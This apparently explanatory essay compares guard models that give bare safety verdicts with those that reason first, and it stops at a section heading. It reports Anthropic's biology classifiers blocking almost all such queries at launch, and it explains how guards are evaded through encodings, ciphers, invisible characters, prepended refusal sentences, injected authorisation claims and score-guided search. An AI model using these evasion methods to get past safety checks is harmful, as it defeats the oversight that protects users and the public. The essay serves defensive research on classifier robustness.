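# Are safety classifiers that give no reasons easier to evade than those that explain their verdicts?

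## What a safety classifier does, with and without written reasoning

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a request to another AI system, or that system's reply, as safe or unsafe. The protected system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to what a user types. Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways to word a request so that the LLM complies. An input written for that purpose is called a jailbreak. A guard model adds a separate check that the jailbreak must also pass.

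A single-pass classifier gives its verdict directly, as a label or a score. A reasoning guard first writes a rationale for why the content is safe or unsafe, then gives its verdict. Some researchers expect writing a rationale to make a guard harder to fool. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *ThinkGuard* that guards which only predict labels are especially vulnerable to adversarial prompts, because they don't reason deliberately about intent and context. Na (2026) replies in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that nobody has yet shown that moderation needs such reasoning. The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things.

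The earliest filters matched keywords and fixed patterns. They were fast and easy to inspect, but they missed any wording that nobody had listed. Moderation classifiers trained on labelled examples came next. *Llama Guard* (2023) then used an LLM as the classifier, fine-tuned to read a conversation and write a label. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak defences, describes a later shift among LLM-based guards from judging immediately to analysing first. *GuardReasoner* (2025) is the reasoning guard that later papers most often use as a baseline. A survey from April 2025, *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, already divided guard models into classifier-based and reasoning-based ones. Researchers also continued to develop guards without written reasoning, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

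### Where the guard sits, and what a flag sets off

An input guard checks the user's request before it reaches the main model, and an output guard checks the reply before it reaches the user. Some guards check both in a single call. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, explains why a product can benefit from both. Blocking a request early avoids running the main model on it. An output guard catches harmful replies to requests that looked innocent, though the system may have to hold text back until the check finishes. Other guards read the main model's internal activations while it runs, which requires access to those activations.

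Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the content and the main model's reply is in fact harmful. The main model may still refuse an input that gets past the guard, and a request disguised heavily enough to get past the guard may also be too obscure for the main model to answer usefully.

When a classifier flags an exchange, the simplest systems replace the reply with a stock refusal, but commercial systems now do more. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes classifiers that can decline a request before any output or cut a reply off midway, after which the system can retry the request on another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires, the request goes to Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities.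 If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message and try again, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced its open-weight reasoning guards, says that OpenAI runs some of its checks asynchronously, so that the user gets a quick reply and the system can still step in later.

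These arrangements affect how easy evasion is. Being able to edit and retry helps an honest user who triggers a false alarm, but it equally helps someone looking for a wording that passes.

### Three designs

Most recent guards are language models, and a language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a guard that writes its analysis before listing the rules a text violates, gives the usual formula for this. The probability of a whole output is a product of terms, one for each token, and each term depends only on the input and the tokens already written:

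P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A guard generates each token based only on the tokens before it, so its rationale *r* can affect its verdict *v* only if it writes the rationale first.

- Verdict only: the guard computes P(v | x) and stops. Llama Guard works this way.
- Reasons then verdict: P(r, v | x) = P(r | x) × P(v | x, r). The rationale is part of what the verdict depends on. GuardReasoner works this way.
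- Verdict then reasons: P(v, r | x) = P(v | x) × P(r | x, v). The rationale depends on the verdict, and the verdict does not depend on the rationale. ThinkGuard works this way.

When the verdict comes first, the probabilities of all the rationales that might follow it add up to 1, so the verdict's probability is P(v | x), the same as if the guard had stopped after the label. The rationale is an after-the-fact explanation. It may be useful to a human reviewer, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who has already obtained the verdict "safe", even if it casts doubt on that verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *REALGUARD* that explanations given after the decision add no reasoning to it.

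When the reasons come first, the formula allows the rationale to change the verdict but does not guarantee that it will. If P(v | x, r) is nearly the same for every rationale the guard is likely to write, generating the rationale takes extra compute without improving accuracy.

Liu and colleagues timed guards of all three designs, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same classification work:

| Guard | Order of output | Time to verdict | Extra time for explanation |
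|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | verdict only | 29 ms | none |
| GuardReasoner-8B | reasons, then verdict | 792 ms | already included |
| ThinkGuard-8B | verdict, then reasons | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | verdict, then reasons | 34 ms | 1,159 ms |

A guard described as a reasoning model may not reason before it gives a verdict. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents its guard as "reasoning-centric", but the first token the model writes is the risk decision, the probability of that token is the confidence score, and an explanation follows only on request. For the purpose of evasion, it is a single-pass classifier. Some guards can also run either way with the same weights. Artificial Analysis tested NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 8B twice each, once with an instruction to reason first and once with an instruction to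 answer immediately.

Explanations can help a guard that gives its verdict first if they are used in training. Wen and colleagues trained ThinkGuard on the sum of two losses, one for predicting the label and one for writing a critique that justifies it. Both losses adjust the same weights, so learning to write critiques can change P(v | x) even if the guard never writes a critique in use. They compared ThinkGuard with the same base model fine-tuned on labels alone. Averaged over four benchmarks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, defined below) was 74.8 with critiques and 72.3 without. The whole gain came from two benchmarks, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. On BeaverTails, which supplied the training examples, the label-only model was slightly ahead, at 83.7 against 82.3.

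They also tried the opposite order. With 15,000 training examples, the version that explained first reached 78.1% accuracy on BeaverTails, and the version that classified first reached 81.2%. The comparison used one base model, one dataset and no attacker, so it provides little evidence about evasion, but it does show that putting the reasons first doesn't always improve accuracy.

Whether a classifier writes reasons is also separate from whether the user sees them. The refusal that Anthropic's interface returns to a developer includes a category and a sentence such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." A classifier that writes no reasoning could be used with a message like that, and one that does could be used with a refusal that gives no explanation. The quality of the verdict depends on whether the classifier wrote reasons before reaching it, while what the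 user can read affects how much an attacker learns.

### Measuring errors and evasion

A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful items it passes, and its recall is the share it catches, so the two add up to 100%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

None of these numbers involves an attacker. The bypass rate does. Take the harmful items that the guard flags when unmodified, let an attacker disguise them, and count the share that the guard now passes:

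bypass rate = (items flagged when unmodified but passed once attacked) ÷ (items flagged when unmodified)

The measure includes only items that the guard flags when unmodified, because a guard that misses a plainly worded request has made an error without being evaded. Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, the Pass Guardrail Rate, which counts every jailbreak attempt that the guard labels safe and so mixes ordinary misses with successful disguises. Their attack success rate measures the whole system, counting only the attempts that get past the guard and also draw a harmful response from the main model.

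Papers on guard models mostly lead with F1. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and F1 combines it with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Papers usually report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. It is a reasonable summary of accuracy on a given test set, but a bad way to compare robustness, because it depends on how readily each classifier flags content and on how many of the test items are harmful.

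To illustrate the problem, suppose guards A and B each examine 1,000 harmless requests and 100 disguised harmful ones. Each guard flags any request that scores above a threshold. Suppose also that, at every threshold used here, both guards flag all 100 harmful requests in their original wording.

| Invented figures | Harmless requests flagged | False-positive rate | Disguised requests passed | Bypass rate |
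|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A, as supplied | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Guard B, as supplied | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Guard A, threshold lowered | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Guard B, threshold raised | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 45 of 100 | 45% |

As supplied, Guard B looks twice as robust as Guard A only because it flags more of everything. A guard that flagged every request would have a bypass rate of zero, but it would make the product unusable. When both guards are set to the same false-positive rate, whether 8% or 1%, Guard A lets fewer disguised requests through.

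F1 does not reliably reveal this. On the test set above, the guards as supplied score 78 (A) and 64 (B). With 100 harmless requests instead of 1,000 and the same false-positive rates, the same guards score 82 (A) and 88 (B), which reverses their ranking.

Real guards show the same sensitivity. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has an F1 score on harmful requests of 76.5 when its labels are mapped strictly on to safe and unsafe, and 83.7 when they are mapped loosely. Na compared a small single-pass classifier, LeanGuard, with reasoning guards from the GuardReasoner family. Average F1 was 82.9 for LeanGuard and 82.1 for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, but with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The models differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so the gap cannot be attributed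 to the reasoning. The test also measured ordinary recall, without attacks tailored to either guard.

Developers make this trade deliberately. Anthropic tuned the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 "first for robustness" (*Classifier Fallback & Billing*) and accepted that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, so their bypass rate on disguised biology requests would have been very low whether or not they could recognise a disguise. A retrained version, announced in August 2026, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

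### What the attacker knows

A bypass rate also depends on what the attacker had to work with.

- Nothing about the guard. The attacker writes a disguise in advance and hopes that it works. Most benchmarks test this case, using a fixed attack set, a collection of adversarial inputs written without reference to the guard under test.
- The verdict only. The attacker submits a text, learns whether it passed, and tries again. Anthropic's interface is close to this level, since a refusal comes with a policy category and a short description but no score. Each attempt can also cost money: Anthropic bills for some refusals, including those in biology, to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale.
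- The score. A number tells the attacker whether a change of wording brought the text nearer to the threshold, even while the guard is still flagging it. The search can then proceed by small improvements, where an attacker with only the verdict has to wait for an outright success.
- The full weights. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are all available to download. Whoever holds the weights can test as many texts as they like in private and use the guard's internals to direct the search. Hiding the score does not help here. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reads it off Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard by comparing the values that the model assigns to the "safe" and "unsafe" label tokens at the position where the verdict falls.

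An adaptive attack uses the guard's responses or its internals to adjust the input. If a reasoning guard displays its rationale, the attacker can use that too, and Wang and colleagues warn that greater interpretability may make new attacks possible.

### Three questions in one

Whether written reasons make a safety classifier harder to evade is three separate questions, and a classifier can do well on one but badly on another.

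How the two kinds of guard perform on fixed attack sets is the easiest question to test and has by far the most data. A good result shows that a guard recognises existing disguises, but it does not show that the guard would recognise a new one developed specifically against it.

A written rationale could help a classifier withstand adaptive attacks, because the attacker has to get a harmful request past an analysis as well as a label. It could also make the classifier more vulnerable, since the rationale is more text that the attacker's input can influence.

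The robustness of a deployed system also depends on how its operator uses a limited amount of computing time. In Liu and colleagues' timings, GuardReasoner-8B takes about 27 times as long per verdict as Llama Guard 3-8B. An operator could use that time to reason about every request, to run several fast checks at different points in the exchange, or to run a cascade, in which a fast classifier selects the items that a slower one examines. Even if a reasoning guard does better than a single-pass classifier in a one-to-one comparison, running it on all traffic could therefore be the wrong choice, and the single-pass classifier could still be worth putting in front of it.

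## How a single-pass classifier reaches a verdict, and where it fails

A single-pass classifier is fast because it runs the model over the text once and stops at the first meaningful word of output. In Llama Guard and most of its successors, the operator's software places the text inside a template that also contains the guard's instructions. A tokenizer splits this input into tokens, and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers update these vectors in turn, and at each layer a token's vector can take in information from the tokens before it. By the last layer, the vector at the final position can draw on the entire input, and the model uses that vector to produce the verdict.

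### From the last vector to a score

*SEALGuard* (2025), which presents a guard for Southeast Asian languages, describes the next step. A linear layer turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (152,064 tokens in SEALGuard's case). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the most probable token becomes the first word of output, "safe" or "unsafe".

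The score needs only two of those logits. Write ℓ_U for the logit of the "unsafe" token and ℓ_S for the logit of the "safe" token. Then

P(unsafe) = exp(ℓ_U) ÷ (exp(ℓ_U) + exp(ℓ_S)) = σ(ℓ_U − ℓ_S), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

P(unsafe) depends only on the difference between the two logits. The guard flags the text if P(unsafe) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. Picking the more likely label is the same as setting τ to 0.5.

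*Granite Guardian* (2024) describes this two-token calculation as typical, but IBM's guard adds up the probabilities of all the high-ranking tokens that contain "Yes" or "No", because the same answer can be spelled in several ways. The result also depends on the position at which the logits are read. One of the guards in *Unread or Unenforced?* writes two line breaks before its verdict, so reading the logits at the first position made it appear to block nothing when it actually blocks almost everything.

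Here is an example with invented logits:

| Text | ℓ_U | ℓ_S | P(unsafe) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, plainly worded | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.82 | flagged | flagged |
| Same request, slightly reworded | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.62 | flagged | flagged |
| Same request, disguised | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.40 | passed | flagged |
| Harmless request on a sensitive subject | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.38 | passed | flagged |

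Lowering the threshold catches the disguised request but also flags the harmless one. Designers of real systems choose between similar values. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla with a threshold of 0.43 and an alternative of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts. If the guard does not refuse a prompt but no label is clearly the most likely, it sends the prompt for review.

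A linear probe uses the same logistic function. It takes a vector h from inside a model and computes

P(unsafe) = σ(w · h + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to labelled examples. The label-token score is a special case of this. Each logit is a linear function of the final vector, so the difference between two logits is linear as well, and the last step of a single-pass guard amounts to a linear probe on its own final layer. What makes separate probes useful is that they can read any layer of any model, including the protected model, which the operator is running anyway.

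### Reliance on surface patterns

Training adjusts a guard's weights until the guard labels the training examples correctly. It can do this by relying on any feature that separates those examples, even one that has little to do with harm. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this problem in neural networks generally. Once a network finds a predictive feature, its decisions may depend entirely on that feature, even if it is an accident of how the data was assembled.

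Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that guards are especially prone to shortcuts because their training rewards them for a single verdict token and never requires them to account for the rest of the text. WildGuard, for example, correctly passed only 77% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words. The paper's own guard, which also writes no reasons but compares how well the "safe" and "unsafe" labels each explain the text, passed 88%. But Llama Guard 3, a conventional single-pass classifier, passed 95%, so training on one token can't be the whole explanation. Llama Guard 3 did worse on average at classifying a mixture of harmful and harmless items, which suggests that some of the difference comes from how readily each guard flags anything.

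Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced one shortcut to training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data could learn that refusal language means a reply is safe, whatever else the reply contains. They added a stock refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful replies and counted how often the verdict changed from harmful to unharmful. They tried three refusal sentences per reply, and three other sentences as a control.

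| Guard | Written reasoning | Training data | Changed by a refusal sentence | Changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | none | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | before the verdict | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | before the verdict | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | none | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | used in training | derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

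These percentages are shares of all 282 replies. WildGuard initially caught only 67% of the replies, so its bypass rate among those it caught was about 56%.

GuardReasoner shares this weakness even though it writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Its training data has almost the same imbalance as WildGuard's, with under 1% of refusals labelled harmful. The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data, which includes a wider range of safe replies, barely reacted to the refusal sentences. In this test, the training data predicts the result better than the presence of reasoning does, but the comparison is suggestive at most because it covers only five guards, which differ in several other ways.

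Feng and colleagues also repaired seven guards without retraining them, by switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of their internal components. Ordinary accuracy stayed roughly the same. WildGuard's figure fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, and GuardReasoner 8B's fell from 16.0% to 8.5%.

### A fixed amount of computation

In a single pass, every token goes through the same number of layers, however hard the text is to interpret. If an attacker has encoded a request, the guard has to decode and judge it within those layers. A reasoning guard could first write the request in plain words and then judge that version, because each token it writes adds another pass through the model that can build on the earlier ones. Of the four proposed causes of evasion, this fixed limit gives written reasoning the clearest advantage.

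*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that nobody can open it without a set amount of computation. The paper constructs a language model that has enough time to open such a puzzle and follow the harmful instructions inside, while the faster filter does not have time to open it.

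Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary disguises defeat ordinary guards. The theorem concerns total running time, whatever form the computation takes, so it could still apply to a small reasoning guard that runs much faster than the larger model it protects. The theorem supports giving a guard more computation, but not specifically using that computation to write out its reasoning.

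A classifier may be able to rely on the protected model to decipher a request. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a detector that reads the protected model's internal vectors while the model generates a reply. The model has to decipher an enciphered request to answer it, and the detector can pick up the harmful meaning at that point. The detector writes no rationale, and it reduced the average success rate of cipher attacks to roughly 14%.

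### A score that can guide an attacker

In the invented example above, rewording the request lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.62 without changing the verdict. An attacker who sees scores can tell that the rewording helped and keep revising from there. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate which changes to the input vectors would reduce the score fastest.

The formula is smooth in the logits, but the score can still jump when the wording changes. Lek and colleagues fed test prompts to guards a tenth at a time, from left to right, and recorded the score at each step. Conventional guards often went from a low score to near-certainty as soon as one alarming fragment appeared. Such jumps would hinder a search that relies on many small improvements, but an attacker can also use them to identify exactly which fragment to change.

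A reasoning guard has a score too, but it is harder to observe. Its overall probability of a verdict is an average over all the rationales it might write:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r)

Each run gives the score for one rationale. If the guard samples its output at random, a change in the score may come from a different rationale rather than from the attacker's edit, and the attacker would need repeated runs to separate the two effects. A search therefore takes more runs, but it is still possible, and an attacker who sees only verdicts can carry one out whether or not the guard writes a rationale.

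### Instructions and evidence in one input

A guard built on a language model receives its instructions and the untrusted text as a single sequence of tokens. The template marks the boundary between them, but the model treats the two differently only to the extent that it has been trained to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use the term prompt injection for inputs that cause a model to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. Against a guard, an attacker would use prompt injection to try to influence the verdict directly, rather than to hide what the request is about.

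Even without an attacker, guards sometimes let one part of their input affect their verdict on another. Lek and colleagues tested whether the user's request affected verdicts that should have depended on the reply. For WildGuard and several other guards, the verdict changed in about 30% of cases. Guards with separate templates for judging requests and replies mostly avoided the problem, which suggests that the input format accounts for much of it.

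Reasoning guards are also vulnerable to injected text, which can influence their rationale as well. If a guard writes "the user has authorisation for this" because the input claimed so, its verdict will then depend partly on that sentence. Some single-pass designs are less vulnerable because they have no written instructions for an attacker to override. BanglaVeilGuard's simple classifier over text features is one example, although misleading text can still change its score.

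### A test of Llama Guard on disguised prompts

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, ran a small preliminary test that shows how far detection can fall when harmful prompts are disguised. They sampled 100 harmful prompts from the Aegis dataset, disguised each one in three ways, and gave the originals and the 300 disguised versions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

| Form of the prompt | Number tested | Blocked | Bypass rate implied |
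|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 100 | 72% | – |
| Wrapped in a role-play template | 100 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Embedded in program code | 100 | 20% | 72–100% |
| Re-encoded as a string of characters | 100 | 12% | 83–100% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. It gives ranges because the published percentages don't show how many of the 72 prompts the guard blocked in plain form it also blocked in disguised form. The guard missed the other 28 prompts even in plain wording, so the encoding's bypass rate is not simply 88%.

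With 100 prompts per row, the difference between 20% and 12% could partly be chance, but the fall from 72% to either is too large to be chance. The test included no disguised harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure the false-positive rate on disguised text. The result is also from 2025 and applies to an older guard. Yang and colleagues use Llama Guard 3 in their later experiments, and Meta has released Llama Guard 4. The figures are good evidence that this classifier handled unfamiliar formats badly, but weak evidence about current classifiers.

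### Is missing reasoning the cause?

We can't conclude that a lack of reasoning caused Llama Guard to fail, because the test included no reasoning guard and at least three other explanations fit the same numbers.

The simplest explanation for Llama Guard's misses is that it had seen too few disguised prompts in training. Yang and colleagues, in the main AdaptiveGuard experiments, updated guards on disguised prompts one at a time and measured detection on 50 others of the same type. Llama Guard reached its best detection rate after a median of 4 updates, although some disguises took as many as 44. A much smaller classifier, with 137 million parameters, needed a median of 2. Neither model writes out any reasoning. However, the experiment included no harmless prompts in the same formats, so the guards may have learned to flag the disguise itself. A guard that blocked all encoded text would score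 perfectly on this test but would also block harmless encoded text, such as programmers use.

The same group found a similar effect on a larger scale in *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), using more than 22,000 prompts and ten kinds of attack. Llama Guard detected 57.7% of the disguised prompts before fine-tuning and 91.7% after, though the fine-tuning changed only 0.05% of its parameters. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that training on the relevant attacks also made Llama Guard 3 better at ranking jailbreaks above safe prompts. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, but reached only 0.76 for harmful tasks split into innocent-looking questions. Writing reasons about one such question would not obviously help either, because the evidence of harm lies in the other questions.

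Another explanation is that the classifier cannot read the text. In the DecipherGuard study, adding software that decoded or translated prompts before they reached an otherwise unchanged Llama Guard raised detection by 18.6 points. The classifier could evidently recognise many of these requests once they were in plain English. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) relies on the same step, because encoded prompts otherwise look much like harmless ones to its classifier. Such software only reverses encodings its developers anticipated, so a guard that works out unfamiliar encodings for itself could still be useful.

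Whether a reasoning guard could decode disguised text before giving its verdict depends on the underlying model. *Unread or Unenforced?* tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 19 ways of encoding or rearranging text, and separately asked each guard's base model to restore the original. Llama Guard's base model never succeeded on 12 of the 19, and WildGuard's never did on 14. A reasoning guard built on either model would probably fail to recover the text in those cases, unless its training added the missing skill.

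The same study tested whether guards pass disguised requests because they fail to detect the harmful content or despite detecting it. It fitted linear probes to the guards' internal vectors on plain prompts, then applied them unchanged to disguised ones. In the first analysis, the probe flagged 77% of prompts written in one cipher as harmful, while Llama Guard blocked none of them. This did not show that Llama Guard had detected the harmful content, because the base model could not decode that cipher at all and the probe was picking up surface features.

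After stricter controls, only one disguise, inserting invisible characters, still gave clear evidence that the guards passed harmful content they could read. This happened for about 8 in 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard and 7 in 100 with WildGuard. Neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 prompts written in real ciphers, and the method could not establish whether the guards had read any of that content. Even the invisible-character results show only that the information was present, because nobody has yet tested whether the verdict depends on it.

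One result from that study counts against the idea that single-pass classifiers fail because they don't write out their reasoning. Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts written in a wider form of ordinary letters, while WildGuard blocked none. Both are single-pass classifiers of similar size, so something other than written reasoning must explain the difference.

Size is the third alternative. Feng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger guard in each of three families, and refusal sentences misled the smaller guard more often, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average. GuardReasoner was one of the three families, so small reasoning guards have this problem too.

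If a single-pass classifier's fixed amount of computation is one cause of evasion, reasoning should help most with disguises that the base model can undo in several steps but not in one. It should help much less where the model can't undo the disguise at all, or where it learned the wrong cue from its training data. Testing this requires two classifiers with the same base model and training examples, only one of which writes its reasons before its verdict.

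## How a guard model is trained to reason before it judges

As the previous section noted, a reasoning guard's overall probability of giving a verdict is an average over all the rationales it might write:

P(v | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

- x is the content the guard has to judge, together with the guard's instructions.
- r is one possible rationale, and P(r | x) is the probability that the guard writes it after reading x.
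- v is the verdict, and P(v | x, r) is the probability of that verdict once the guard has both the content and the rationale to go on.
- Σ_r adds up the products for every rationale the guard could write.

Computing this sum is impractical because there are too many possible rationales. Instead, the guard generates one rationale and then a verdict based on it.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sum is not the probability the same model would give if it answered immediately. A model might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 when it answers immediately and 0.7 when it reasons first, or the other way round. For robustness, it matters which of the two probabilities an attacker can lower more easily.

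### A disguised request, worked through

Suppose a book club runs a chatbot about a murder mystery, with a guard model that enforces a two-clause policy. Clause 1 forbids revealing the murderer. Clause 2 extends the ban to readers who claim to have finished the book. A reader says he is icing a cake for the club's party and asks how to spell the name of the person the police take away in the last chapter.

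The guard should flag this request, even though it never mentions a murderer or a spoiler. To do that, the guard has to infer that the reader is really asking for a name, that the person arrested at the end of a mystery is probably the murderer, and that giving the name would therefore break clause 1.

A single-pass classifier has to make these inferences inside its layers, and words like "cake" and "party" may move its score towards "safe". It could still judge the request correctly if its training data contained similar requests, because it might have learned to associate questions about last chapters with spoilers.

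A reasoning guard can write down its inferences one at a time. Once it has written "the reader wants the name of the person arrested at the end", it can use that sentence to work out who that person is, and then compare the result with the policy.

### The case for writing reasons

One argument for reasoning first is that writing gives the guard more computation than a single pass. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, the number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it answers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing T intermediate tokens first raises that limit to roughly T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends heavily on how much the model writes. A very short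 chain of thought adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds clear new abilities, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. They also matter more for some disguises than others. The cake request needs only three inferences, and a typical guard has dozens of layers, so depth alone would not stop a single-pass classifier from catching it. Depth is more likely to be a problem with text encoded several times over, because the guard has to undo the encodings one at a time, starting with the outermost.

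But extra computation doesn't always require readable reasons. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), a model did just as well on certain artificial tasks when its written steps were replaced with filler, such as a row of dots. Filler can't replace written steps on every problem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), almost all known results place transformers without written steps in TC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Enough written steps take them beyond TC⁰, but filler tokens don't.

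Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to guard models. REALGUARD's training starts with written rationales and replaces them in stages with hidden vectors that the model feeds back to itself as input. The trained guard does extra computation before its verdict but writes an explanation only on request. If such a guard proved as robust as one that writes its reasons, the benefit would come from the extra computation and wouldn't require written reasons.

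The words themselves could help by restating disguised content plainly. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives a condition for an intermediate text to be useful: the direct answer must be harder to model than the two steps of writing the text and then answering with its help. The cake request plausibly meets this condition. Guards see few requests about icing the names of arrested characters, but once the guard has written "this asks who the murderer is", the remaining judgement is one it has probably seen many times.

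Writing out its reasons also lets the guard apply a policy clause by clause. A guard that checks clause 2 explicitly is less likely to skip it when a reader says he has finished the book. Na doubts that ordinary moderation needs reasoning but agrees that it should help when a policy has several steps, rules combine, or the guard has to look something up.

### The case against

The rationale comes from the same text that the attacker wrote. Na expresses part of this problem in terms of information. If R is a rationale that the guard generates from the input X alone, and Y is the correct verdict, then

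I(Y; R | X) = 0

This means that the rationale tells someone who already has the input nothing more about the correct verdict. The rationale could still make the verdict easier to compute, as Na accepts, so the equation shows only that a rationale is not independent evidence, not that reasoning is useless. A human reviewer who checks a guard's decision might know something that the attacker did not supply, whereas the rationale contains only the guard's interpretation of the attacker's text.

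An attacker can also target the rationale instead of the verdict. Suppose the reader in the example adds that everyone at the party has finished the book. This claim makes no difference under clause 2, but it might change the rationale the guard writes. To simplify the arithmetic, the table below allows only two rationales and assumes the claim affects only which one the guard writes.

| Invented figures | Chance of a flag after this rationale | Chance of writing it, original request | Chance of writing it, claim added |
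|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer would name the murderer, so clause 1 applies" | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| "The reader wants help with a cake" | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Overall chance of a flag | – | about 70% | about 31% |

The attack succeeds entirely by raising P(r | x) for the misleading rationale, while the guard classifies as well from each rationale as it did before. A single-pass classifier has no separate rationale step to attack, although the same false claim could lower its score directly.

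The table also shows a weakness of random sampling. If the guard samples a new rationale each time, the original request has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, so someone who sends it three times has about a 66% chance of getting it through at least once. An operator can prevent this by making the guard's output deterministic or by storing earlier verdicts and reusing them.

Reasoning makes a guard harder to fool if training teaches it to reliably restate disguised text in plain terms, but easier to fool if it learns to repeat the attacker's framing. The formula alone doesn't determine which of these training will produce.

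### GuardReasoner: learning from written rationales

Moderation datasets usually supply labels without reasons, so training a guard to reason starts with writing the reasons. *GuardReasoner* gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the prompts, replies and correct labels from four public datasets and had it write a step-by-step analysis leading to each sample's labels. This produced 127,544 samples containing 460,659 reasoning steps, an average of 3.6 per sample. About two thirds of the samples came from WildGuard's training data.

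GPT-4o received the correct label before writing each rationale, so the rationales show how to justify that label but may not show how to find it when the text is misleading.

The next stage was supervised training. The guard learned to reproduce each rationale r and its labels v from the input x, by minimising

−log P(r, v | x) = −log P(r | x) − log P(v | x, r)

The two terms on the right match the two factors in the decomposition. The first trains the guard to write rationales like GPT-4o's, and the second trains it to draw the right verdict from them. The verdict covers whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

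The last stage focused on samples near the guard's decision boundary. The guard answered each training sample several times with random sampling, and the sample counted as hard if some answers were right and others wrong. Three more guards, trained on different subsets of the data, added more hard samples. This produced 14,000 to 23,000 pairs, depending on the size of the guard, each with one correct and one incorrect output for the same input.

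Training on the pairs used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. For each pair, the loss is

−α × log σ(A − B)

where σ is the logistic function. A measures how much more likely the correct output has become since the start of this stage, on a logarithmic scale, and B measures the same for the incorrect output. The loss falls as A rises above B. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is larger for samples that the guard usually gets wrong.

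A sample counts as hard if the guard's verdict on it changes from one run to the next, often along with the rationale. Training favours the runs whose verdict matches the label, so a muddled rationale that ends in the right verdict still counts as a good example. The hard samples were not adversarial, since nobody searched for new wording that would defeat the guard.

### Where GuardReasoner's 20.84 points come from

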